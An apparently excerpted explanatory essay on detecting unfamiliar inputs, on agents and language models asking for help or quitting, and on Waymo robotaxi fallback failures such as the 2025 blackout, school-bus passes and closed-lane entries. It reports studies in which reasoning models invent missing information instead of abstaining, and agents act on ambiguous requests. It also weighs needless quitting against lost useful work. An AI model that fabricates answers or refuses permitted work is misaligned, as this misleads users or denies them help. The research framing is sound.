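A system can use a generative model, which learns how likely each possible input is, to flag unlikely inputs, but this method can miss unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such models rated images from other distributions as more likely than images from their own training distribution. A biased coin shows how this can happen. If it lands heads 90% of the time, 100 flips usually give about 90 heads. Yet the single most likely sequence is 100 heads in a row, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely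 as any particular sequence with 90 heads. Results near 90 heads are common only because there are so many such sequences. A detector that flags unlikely sequences would therefore accept 100 heads and flag normal flips. In the same way, an image can have a higher likelihood than the training images without resembling any of them.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. The developer adds a set of sample outliers and trains the classifier to be unsure about them:

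$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{familiar}}\,\ell(f(x),y) \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\ \text{outlier}}\,\ell(f(x'),u).$$

Here $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the outliers. This method also trains on an extra distribution, but the model learns to assign low confidence to its predictions on the new examples rather than to classify them correctly.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

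Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 20% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and 95 of those set off the alarm. So do 1,980 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+1980} \approx 4.6\%.$$

People would have to check about a fifth of all inputs, and more than 95% of those would be familiar. Checking the flagged inputs is worthwhile only if an error costs at least 22 times as much as a check, even if the model is wrong on every unfamiliar input and right on every familiar one. For half of the flagged inputs to be unfamiliar, the detector would have to flag only about 1% of familiar ones.

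This detector is very good by the usual measure, with an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two normal curves with the same spread. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would have to flag 74% of familiar inputs to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. About 1.3% of the inputs it flagged would be unfamiliar, which is hardly better than picking inputs at random. AUROC doesn't show how many alarms are false because it compares one familiar input with one unfamiliar input, regardless of how rare the unfamiliar ones are.

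### Benchmark results

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides a common test for 40 detection methods. A network trains on one collection of images, and the detector has to decide whether each new image comes from that collection or is an outlier, an image of something else. The outliers form two groups, one harder to tell from the familiar images than the other. Developers may tune a detector on sample outliers, but these can't share categories with the outliers in the test. An earlier version of the benchmark broke this rule for methods that train on outliers, which made their task trivial.

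These are the AUROCs for two of the basic methods:

| Familiar images | Top probability, hard | Top probability, easy | Feature distance, hard | Feature distance, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

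No method won on every dataset. A refined version of feature distance scored 0.77 and 0.86 on the full ImageNet, slightly better than using the top probability. The gap between hard and easy images on ImageNet arises partly because the benchmark classifies the foreign collections by how well detectors did on them.

All of these foreign images show new kinds of object. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) instead tested detectors on familiar kinds of object in new conditions, mostly using OpenOOD's versions of the methods:

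| Shifted images | Top probability | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected like the originals (ImageNetV2) | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Drawings, paintings and other renditions | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Photographs with added noise, blur or similar damage | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Feature distance was much better than the top probability at recognising renditions, though it had been much worse on new objects. The two studies used different networks, so the kind of shift may not be the only reason for the reversal.

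Detection results on ImageNetV2 are close to guessing, yet most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on those photographs. A shift can therefore do considerable harm without being detected. This is partly because no single photograph in ImageNetV2 needs to look odd. Similarly, each July patient at the clinic with the symptom checker looked like a January patient, and only the mix of patients had changed. A detector that scores inputs one by one can't pick up such a change, so developers would have to compare whole batches of inputs with the training data.

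### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that small improvements won't fix these methods, because they measure the wrong thing. The developer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but the top probability measures whether the model is uncertain which familiar class to choose, and feature distance measures whether the input produces unusual features. An input from a different distribution can produce a confident prediction and ordinary features, so both methods can miss it.

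In the simplest example, a network learned to tell cats, trucks and aeroplanes apart with 95% accuracy. The task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, so the network gave dogs almost the same features as cats. Feature distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

One experiment tested whether a better unfamiliarity score could help by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which gave it information that a real detector doesn't have. The classifier still couldn't fully separate ImageNet's objects from similar foreign ones, because the features lacked some of the necessary information. Features from larger networks trained on more data improved the results, but slowly. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect.

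Other failures came from using too many features. Computing the distance from only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one collection of unfamiliar inputs did worse on others, so a developer can't choose the combinations without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the system will receive.

A model's top probability can be low for familiar pictures and high for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so the model is unsure which label to give. The AUROC for telling these pictures from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. The model was also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs. In tests of 14 networks, with a cut-off that flagged 5% of familiar images, detectors based on the networks' outputs missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. If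 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, fewer than 8% of these detectors' alarms would be correct.

Li and colleagues also object to ensembles. With enough training data, all the networks learn the same rule and their predictions no longer differ, even though a dog is still an unfamiliar input. In a small experiment that approximated this kind of uncertainty, detection got worse as the training set grew.

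Their objection to likelihood uses Bayes' rule. The chance that $x$ is foreign depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{foreign})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})},$$

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and foreign inputs are numbers scattered around 2, both with a spread of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 as being just as strange as 2, and has an AUROC of 0.86 as a detector. A very bad model that treats every lower number as more familiar has an AUROC of 0.92, because the foreign numbers happen to be high. Making the model of the familiar data more accurate can therefore make detection worse.

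This is a strong criticism of using these scores to find unfamiliar inputs, but a supervisor mainly needs to know when the model is about to be wrong. The supervisor may need to check a familiar picture with several objects, but not an unfamiliar-looking sketch that the model names correctly. Some of the errors Li and colleagues count would therefore be harmless in practice. Confidently calling the dog a cat is a failure by either standard.

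Their argument also implies that the two remedies of 2016 conflict. Broad training and augmentation teach a model to give the same answer to a photograph and a sketch of the same object. The more completely it learns this, the harder it is to tell from its answer which one it received. The results of Gabetni and colleagues fit this explanation. In their network, the middle layers separated shifted images from ordinary ones better than the last layers, which are more specialised in naming the object. A developer may therefore be able to use the final layer for the answer and an earlier one to detect unfamiliar inputs.

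### Detectors under distribution shift

Detectors can also learn from examples of a shift, but they may then fail when the shift changes. Gabetni and colleagues built one that needs a set of familiar images and an unlabelled pool containing some shifted images. It labels the pool images nearest to the familiar ones and those farthest from them, extends these labels step by step to neighbouring images, and then trains a classifier on the result. Its AUROC averaged 0.98 when half the pool was shifted and 0.92 when only 5% was.

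These scores are for the kind of shift that was in the pool. The researchers also tested each detector on the three other kinds:

| Shift in the pool | ImageNetV2 | Renditions | AI-generated | Noise and blur | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Renditions | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| AI-generated | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
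| Noise and blur | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

A detector that was almost perfect at recognising noise and blur performed close to chance on AI-generated pictures. But all the transferred detectors beat the standard methods on ImageNetV2, so some of what they learned did transfer. A detector trained on several kinds of shift might transfer better, but this experiment used only one kind at a time.

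Training on sample outliers has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "anything else" class that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes. In another test, outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar images but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural images used as outliers.

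Outlier exposure can also undo some of the benefit of varied training. In the same test, it lowered the network's accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%. The network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of pictures, including some it could otherwise have named correctly. Developers therefore have to decide which changes the model should handle and which should make it stop. For example, a network trained to recognise only cats, trucks and aeroplanes should probably still name a sketch of a cat, but stop when shown a dog.

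### Agents that should ask for help

For an agent, the change that matters may be a small part of a familiar scene. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this with CoinRun agents that had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor who knew the real goal, and did so when its highest action probability fell below a cut-off, such as the 20th percentile of the values from ordinary levels. This rule and four similar ones always did better than never asking, but that is a weak test because a mentor can also help an agent that asks at random.

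A follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, used a stricter test. Once the agent asked for help, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level. The study compared each method with an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Asking when the agent's top probability was low beat this baseline, but using an ensemble or SVDD did not. SVDD encloses the familiar data in a sphere and measures how far an input lies from its centre. Plaut describes even the best methods as only moderately successful.

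The other method that did well didn't look at the scene at all. At every step, the agent asked with the same small probability $q$, so the chance that it had asked by step $n$ was

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 1\%$, the chance that the agent has asked for help at least once is about 39% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. An agent that gets the coin quickly seldom asks, while one that has run past the coin keeps going until it asks. Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. If the far wall killed the agent, many requests would come too late.

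Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers designed them to detect. The small vase on the coffee robot's table poses the same difficulty.

An older CoinRun experiment gives a more favourable result for ensembles. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) combined five agents that had trained on only a few levels. When the agents chose actions jointly, they were no safer on average than a single agent. But when they had trained on ten levels, their disagreement about future reward helped to predict a catastrophe one step ahead. Ten levels is very little data, and disagreement should be most useful with little data if Li and colleagues' argument is right. One step may also be too little warning for a person to take over, though it could be enough for an automatic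 backup.

In these experiments, developers still have to choose a cut-off or a probability of asking. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to learn when to hand control to an expert without encountering either that expert or the new conditions during training. This is closer to the situation developers face before release. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench, provides simulated experts and several environments for testing how well agents do this.

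### Confidence in language models

Language models also assign probabilities to their possible answers. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can be used as a measure of confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% probability are right.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024), the experiment with 15 language models mentioned earlier, also helps explain why researchers had disagreed about whether these probabilities mean anything. According to Plaut, models that haven't been fine-tuned for chat are well calibrated, and the more capable ones are better calibrated, but greater capability doesn't fix the poor calibration of chat models. In both kinds, higher probabilities were more strongly connected with right answers in more capable models. Plaut concludes that chat training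 distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

The experiment didn't compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones, which is hard to do because most developers don't release their training data. Each question also had one right answer among its options. In ordinary use, a question may have no right answer or may leave out information the model needs.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on such questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some lack necessary details, as when a user gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog without mentioning its weight. The researchers made more questions of this last kind by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics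 and science problems. A model passes on an unanswerable question if it says that it doesn't know, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question.

Models abstained on almost all of the unanswerable questions in one dataset but almost none in a dataset of medical questions, with other datasets in between. Making the model larger hardly helped, as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the version with 8 billion. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's in 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

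Training models to reason made the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate on answerable questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason longer before answering improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The researchers suspect that the training reward caused this, because it favours definite answers.

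The models may have detected more than their answers showed, since their written reasoning often expressed doubt before ending in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain. Part of the failure may therefore be in acting on doubt rather than detecting it. Instructing models when to abstain did help, and it did not lead them to refuse many more answerable questions.

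*AbstentionBench* tested models including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. Its results on model size and reasoning suggest that greater ability alone may not solve the problem, but they can't show how today's models behave, since developers may also have changed the training.

More recent work indicates that such training can succeed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents that work on databases and software and can ask a person questions. The paper also reports training a model by rewarding it for asking only when it needed to. On new tasks, a larger share of the model's questions were necessary, it less often failed to ask when it should have, and it completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. The paper takes this as evidence that the model learned a general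 skill of recognising uncertainty it can't resolve alone. That may be right, but databases and software are closely related and the model asked for help in the same way in both, so a test in medicine or household robotics would be harder.

### An experiment that would settle the question for agents

An outside group could test several agents, including a robot, a game-playing program and a language model that uses software tools, by secretly preparing a few dozen changes to each one's surroundings. Some changes, like a vase in the robot's path, would make the agent's usual behaviour harmful. Others, like new wallpaper, would look striking but make no difference. Only about 1% of the test episodes would contain a harmful change, so that false alarms would have a realistic effect.

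Each detector would have the same limited number of requests for help. Its developers would have to set the cut-off beforehand, using only ordinary episodes and outliers they chose themselves. The group would compare the detector with asking at random, asking at a fixed rate per step, and an ideal agent that asks exactly when it is about to cause harm. The score would be the share of the harm prevented by the ideal agent that the detector also prevents. A request would count only if it came early enough for a person or a backup controller to act.

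The group should also test a narrowly trained and a broadly trained version of each agent. If broad training made the remaining mistakes harder to detect, a developer would have to weigh that against having fewer of them.

A detector that prevented most of the avoidable harm across nearly all the changes would show that agents can reliably recognise unfamiliar situations. If it worked only on changes similar to its developers' own outliers, detectors would need varied training data as much as the agents do. If nothing beat asking at a fixed rate, developers would need safeguards that don't depend on detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as regular human checks or a monitor that enforces fixed safety limits.

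## Do planned responses make deployed systems safer?

A system that notices an unfamiliar situation may still do the wrong thing, wait too long for help or get a wrong answer from the person it asks. Tests with language models measure how often a system uses a safe exit when it has one, and driverless taxis show what happens when thousands of machines rely on planned responses in public.

### Permission to quit

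In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest response, stopping. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment where another language model imitates software tools such as a bank account or a smart lock. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one, a user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two.

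Each model worked under three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting, and the second said the model could quit at any time. The third said it must quit if every possible next step might do harm, or if it needed more information to act safely and had no safe way to get it. In the Bitcoin example, the baseline agent sent the money to the first address. Under the second prompt, the agent noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. Under the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

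A judge model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Merely offering the exit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The precise instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, but models differed greatly:

| Model | Safety, baseline | Safety, precise instructions | Helpfulness, baseline | Helpfulness, precise instructions | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
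| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The tiny average loss of helpfulness is a little misleading, because most of the open models hardly ever quit. For the six commercial models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10. That is still a good trade-off, but their baseline helpfulness averaged only 1.2 out of 3, so it had little room to fall. Every task also contained a trap, so the experiment can't measure how often a model with these instructions would quit when given a clear request, which is the drawback most users would notice.

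The safety score favours quitting by design, because an agent that makes no risky tool call gets full marks, even if it does nothing. One of the simulated tools dispatches emergency services, and in an emergency, doing nothing could be the worst choice.

A bigger problem is that no prompt urged caution without offering an exit. The precise instructions did both, but for some models the exit doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. GPT-5 quit 17 of the 144 tasks. If its safety score on all 17 had gone from 0 to 3, its average would have risen by 0.35, and it actually rose by 0.33. Either GPT-5 quit almost only where it would otherwise have made the worst possible mistake, or it also became more careful in the tasks it finished. Llama 3.3 quit three tasks, which can add at most 0.06 to its average, yet its average rose by 0.12. Under the second prompt it never quit and still gained 0.10. Part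 of this may be chance.

Another reason to treat the exact figures with care is that one model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools, judged the results and was among the 12 models tested. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the experiment can't show how much a user would gain from an agent that asks and then continues. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and would like agents to choose between asking, requesting permission and stopping.

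With no mention of quitting in its prompt, GPT-5 scored higher for safety than nine of the other 11 models did with the precise instructions on quitting. Switching to a better model could therefore improve safety more than giving a weaker one the option to quit, though GPT-5 also scored higher when given that option.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo operates driverless taxis. Its cars follow rules for many unusual situations and can send questions to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

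Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation first. These requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, and quotes a resident who found five cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo paused the service that evening, had its cars pull over, and resumed service the next afternoon.

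Waymo's account doesn't include the number of crossings that went wrong, so the figure of 7,000 isn't a success rate. It also leaves out the number of requests, the waiting times and the number of people answering.

A sound rule for when cars should ask for help can still lead to a traffic jam if they ask more often than helpers can respond. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 cars and each request takes a helper one minute. If each car asks once every ten hours, the company gets 100 requests an hour, which two helpers can handle. If each car asks every fifteen minutes, the company gets 4,000 requests an hour and needs 67 helpers.

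Now suppose it has ten helpers. Together they can answer 600 requests an hour, and each moving car makes four an hour, so 150 moving cars keep all ten busy. If the blackout lasts long enough, the other 850 cars end up stopped, each waiting about 85 minutes for an answer, although most of them might have crossed safely without asking.

Plaut replied to the worry about too many requests by saying that nobody should deploy more agents than people can partly supervise. The blackout makes that advice harder to follow, because it shows that companies need to plan for peak load rather than the average. Distribution shift often reaches many systems at once, so a company that can easily supervise its fleet on an ordinary day may be unable to do so on the day when supervision matters most. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, wants the US government to require companies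 to keep backup remote staff for such days, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

More staff may not be enough. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith points out that an outage could also cut the wireless link between cars and helpers, or that cars might reject the helpers' advice. He also suspects that companies in this industry manage their queues of help requests badly. Some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so a helper who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that is still stuck behind another one waiting for help. Waymo's explanation confirms the backlog but doesn't rule out the other problems.

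Waymo's fix is to tell its cars when there is a regional power outage, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This makes sense because one piece of information replaces thousands of nearly identical requests. However, it gives up some of the checking that Waymo introduced as a precaution in its early days. It is also specific to power outages, whereas an earthquake might leave the signals dark, the road cracked and the phone network down.

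Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. He also thinks regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. He and Cummings both want large fleets to require additional permits.

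Koopman is right about the timing, at least with hindsight. Taking the cars off the road required a decision about the whole fleet, and the company had the information to make it, though no single car did. In the invented fleet of 1,000 cars, one or two requests arrive in an ordinary minute, and about 67 arrive in a minute of the blackout. It may be hard to detect a problem from one car's camera image, but a sudden jump in requests from across the fleet is easy to recognise. The company could automatically stop accepting new passengers once the wait for a helper passes, say, two minutes.

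### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars had one rule for this and another against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In the autumn of 2025, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because their software classified them as obstructing it.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes the fault to an August update to the software that predicts what other road users will do. Both rules had existed before the update without this result. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had installed new software that gives priority to staying stopped, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, since a software update can count as a recall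 on its own.

Run-time assurance avoids this kind of fault by keeping the monitor and the backup separate from the learned controller. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles depended on predictions from another part of the system. A planned response that depends on another part of the system needs to be tested again after every update, even one that seems unrelated.

Fixing the conflict between the rules didn't end the violations. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children on 12 January 2026. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

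The car had stopped and sent a clear question to a human helper, but the plan failed because the helper gave the wrong answer. Waymo could program its cars to stay put whenever their cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the helper says. But then a helper couldn't free a car that had misidentified a road sign as a stop arm, and a stuck car can be dangerous too. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

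In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it.

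### Closed lanes, police and floods

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes, and did so again after Waymo changed the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describe later events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
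|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases of cars driving past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, passing between cones |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and begins to resume freeway service |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cases of cars entering closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo makes another update to keep cars away from closed lanes |
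| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |

Waymo said that some cars in the spring incidents failed to recognise the construction zone, and others gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June software addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It clearly didn't solve the problem. It may have made such entries rarer, but we can't tell from these counts, because they don't account for how far the cars drove on freeways or how many closures they met.

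The day after the three cars drove past the cones, another Waymo met a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers says cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed lanes, for which Waymo has no final remedy yet, and the other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished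 the software update for that recall two weeks before filing it.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He argues that driving is partly social behaviour and that companies will have to deal with its endless variations one at a time.

If Hogan is right, written rules have the same weakness as training data that covers only the conditions somebody thought of. A rule for police hand signals fails when the officer disappears from view, just as a model trained on sketches of some objects may fail on sketches of others. A more general rule could do better. For example, "Slow down and stay behind when emergency vehicles behave strangely" would have handled the roadblock even if the system had no information about roadblocks.

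However, general caution only helps if it is strong enough. On 20 April, a Waymo without passengers came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove on. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because the car had already detected the water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company's interim remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high.

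### The failures in proportion

All these failures are rare relative to how much Waymo's cars drive, which was more than 100 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports an earlier claim that they have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

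These are the company's own figures, and a fair comparison has to match the roads, the weather and the times of day, and allow for the many minor crashes that human drivers never report. If the 95% is about right, Waymo's cars had five serious crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. Failures at school buses, closed lanes and dark signals would have to cause another 95 serious crashes before the cars were as dangerous as people. Nothing in the recalls suggests harm on that scale, and Waymo reported no collisions in the school bus or November closed-lane cases.

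However, a good crash record doesn't show that the planned responses work. Cars seldom need them in ordinary driving, which makes up most miles, so a fleet with poor responses could still have a low average crash rate. The crash record also leaves out other harms, such as a row of stopped taxis blocking a fire engine.

The lack of collisions in the rare cases also doesn't show that those cases were safe. Cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the autumn without hitting anyone. If each entry had a 24% chance of causing a collision, independently of the others, there would still be a 5% chance of no collisions in all 11. The true risk is probably much lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid people, but 11 entries are too few to establish that.

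### When stopping is the hazard

When a self-driving car can't continue, it should reach a state of acceptably low risk, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't be classed as able to drive without human backup.

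The car should stop for the school bus, because stopping delays it by a minute or so and driving past endangers children. Stopping short of flood water is usually right too, if the drivers behind can see the car in time. On a freeway, a sudden stop in a moving lane can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. There, the car has to slow down gradually and leave the road, and it needs a plan for when the shoulder is closed or has people working on it.

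A dark traffic light is a harder case, because stopping can be safe for one car but unsafe for a fleet. Hardly anyone notices if one car waits a minute for confirmation, but cars waiting at every junction in a district block the streets, including the ones that ambulances need. Engineers won't discover this problem by testing the fallback policy on a single car.

The same distinction applies to software agents. An agent that quits before sending the Bitcoin leaves the money where it was, but one that quits halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database may leave both databases unusable. The second agent would need to check for missing information before it starts, or be able to undo what it has done.

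Waymo's more dependable measures also involve quitting early. Keeping cars off roads that may flood, or off freeways altogether, means giving up rides, but the cars don't have to recognise the danger and choose the right manoeuvre within seconds. This works only for dangers that someone can forecast or has already met, and it only postpones the problem if the company lifts the restriction before it has a solution.

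### The data that would settle the matter

For language models, the missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers would give the same models four prompts, covering each combination of including or omitting a call for caution and an option to quit. Half the tasks would be clear enough that quitting is a mistake. A person would answer the agents' questions, and a model not being tested would act as judge. The results would separate the effect of the option to quit from that of the call for caution, and show how much useful work is lost to needless quitting.

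Robotaxi companies would have to release more of the data they record. The most useful figures would be how many school buses, closed lanes and dark traffic signals their cars encountered, and how many they handled badly. For each request for help, they could publish the reason, the waiting time, whether the car was blocking traffic and whether the answer was right. Many school buses have cameras that photograph vehicles passing illegally. If school districts also counted the vehicles that stopped, they could compare robotaxis with human drivers at the same buses.

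Companies could also test each fix more rigorously. Waymo already installs new software in stages, and it could choose at random which cars get an update first. But this is slow when failures are rare. If cars wrongly pass one bus in 1,000 and a fix halves that rate, the company needs about 47,000 encounters with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Part of the evidence would therefore have to come from closed-track tests with real buses, officers and cones.

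Ordinary driving cannot show whether a fleet can cope with the next blackout or an earthquake. A regulator could test this with an unannounced drill. The regulator would send the company's real helpers many simulated requests at once, cut the connection to some of the simulated cars and give a few helpers misleading pictures. The fleet would pass if every car was out of the traffic lanes within a time limit the regulator had set beforehand.
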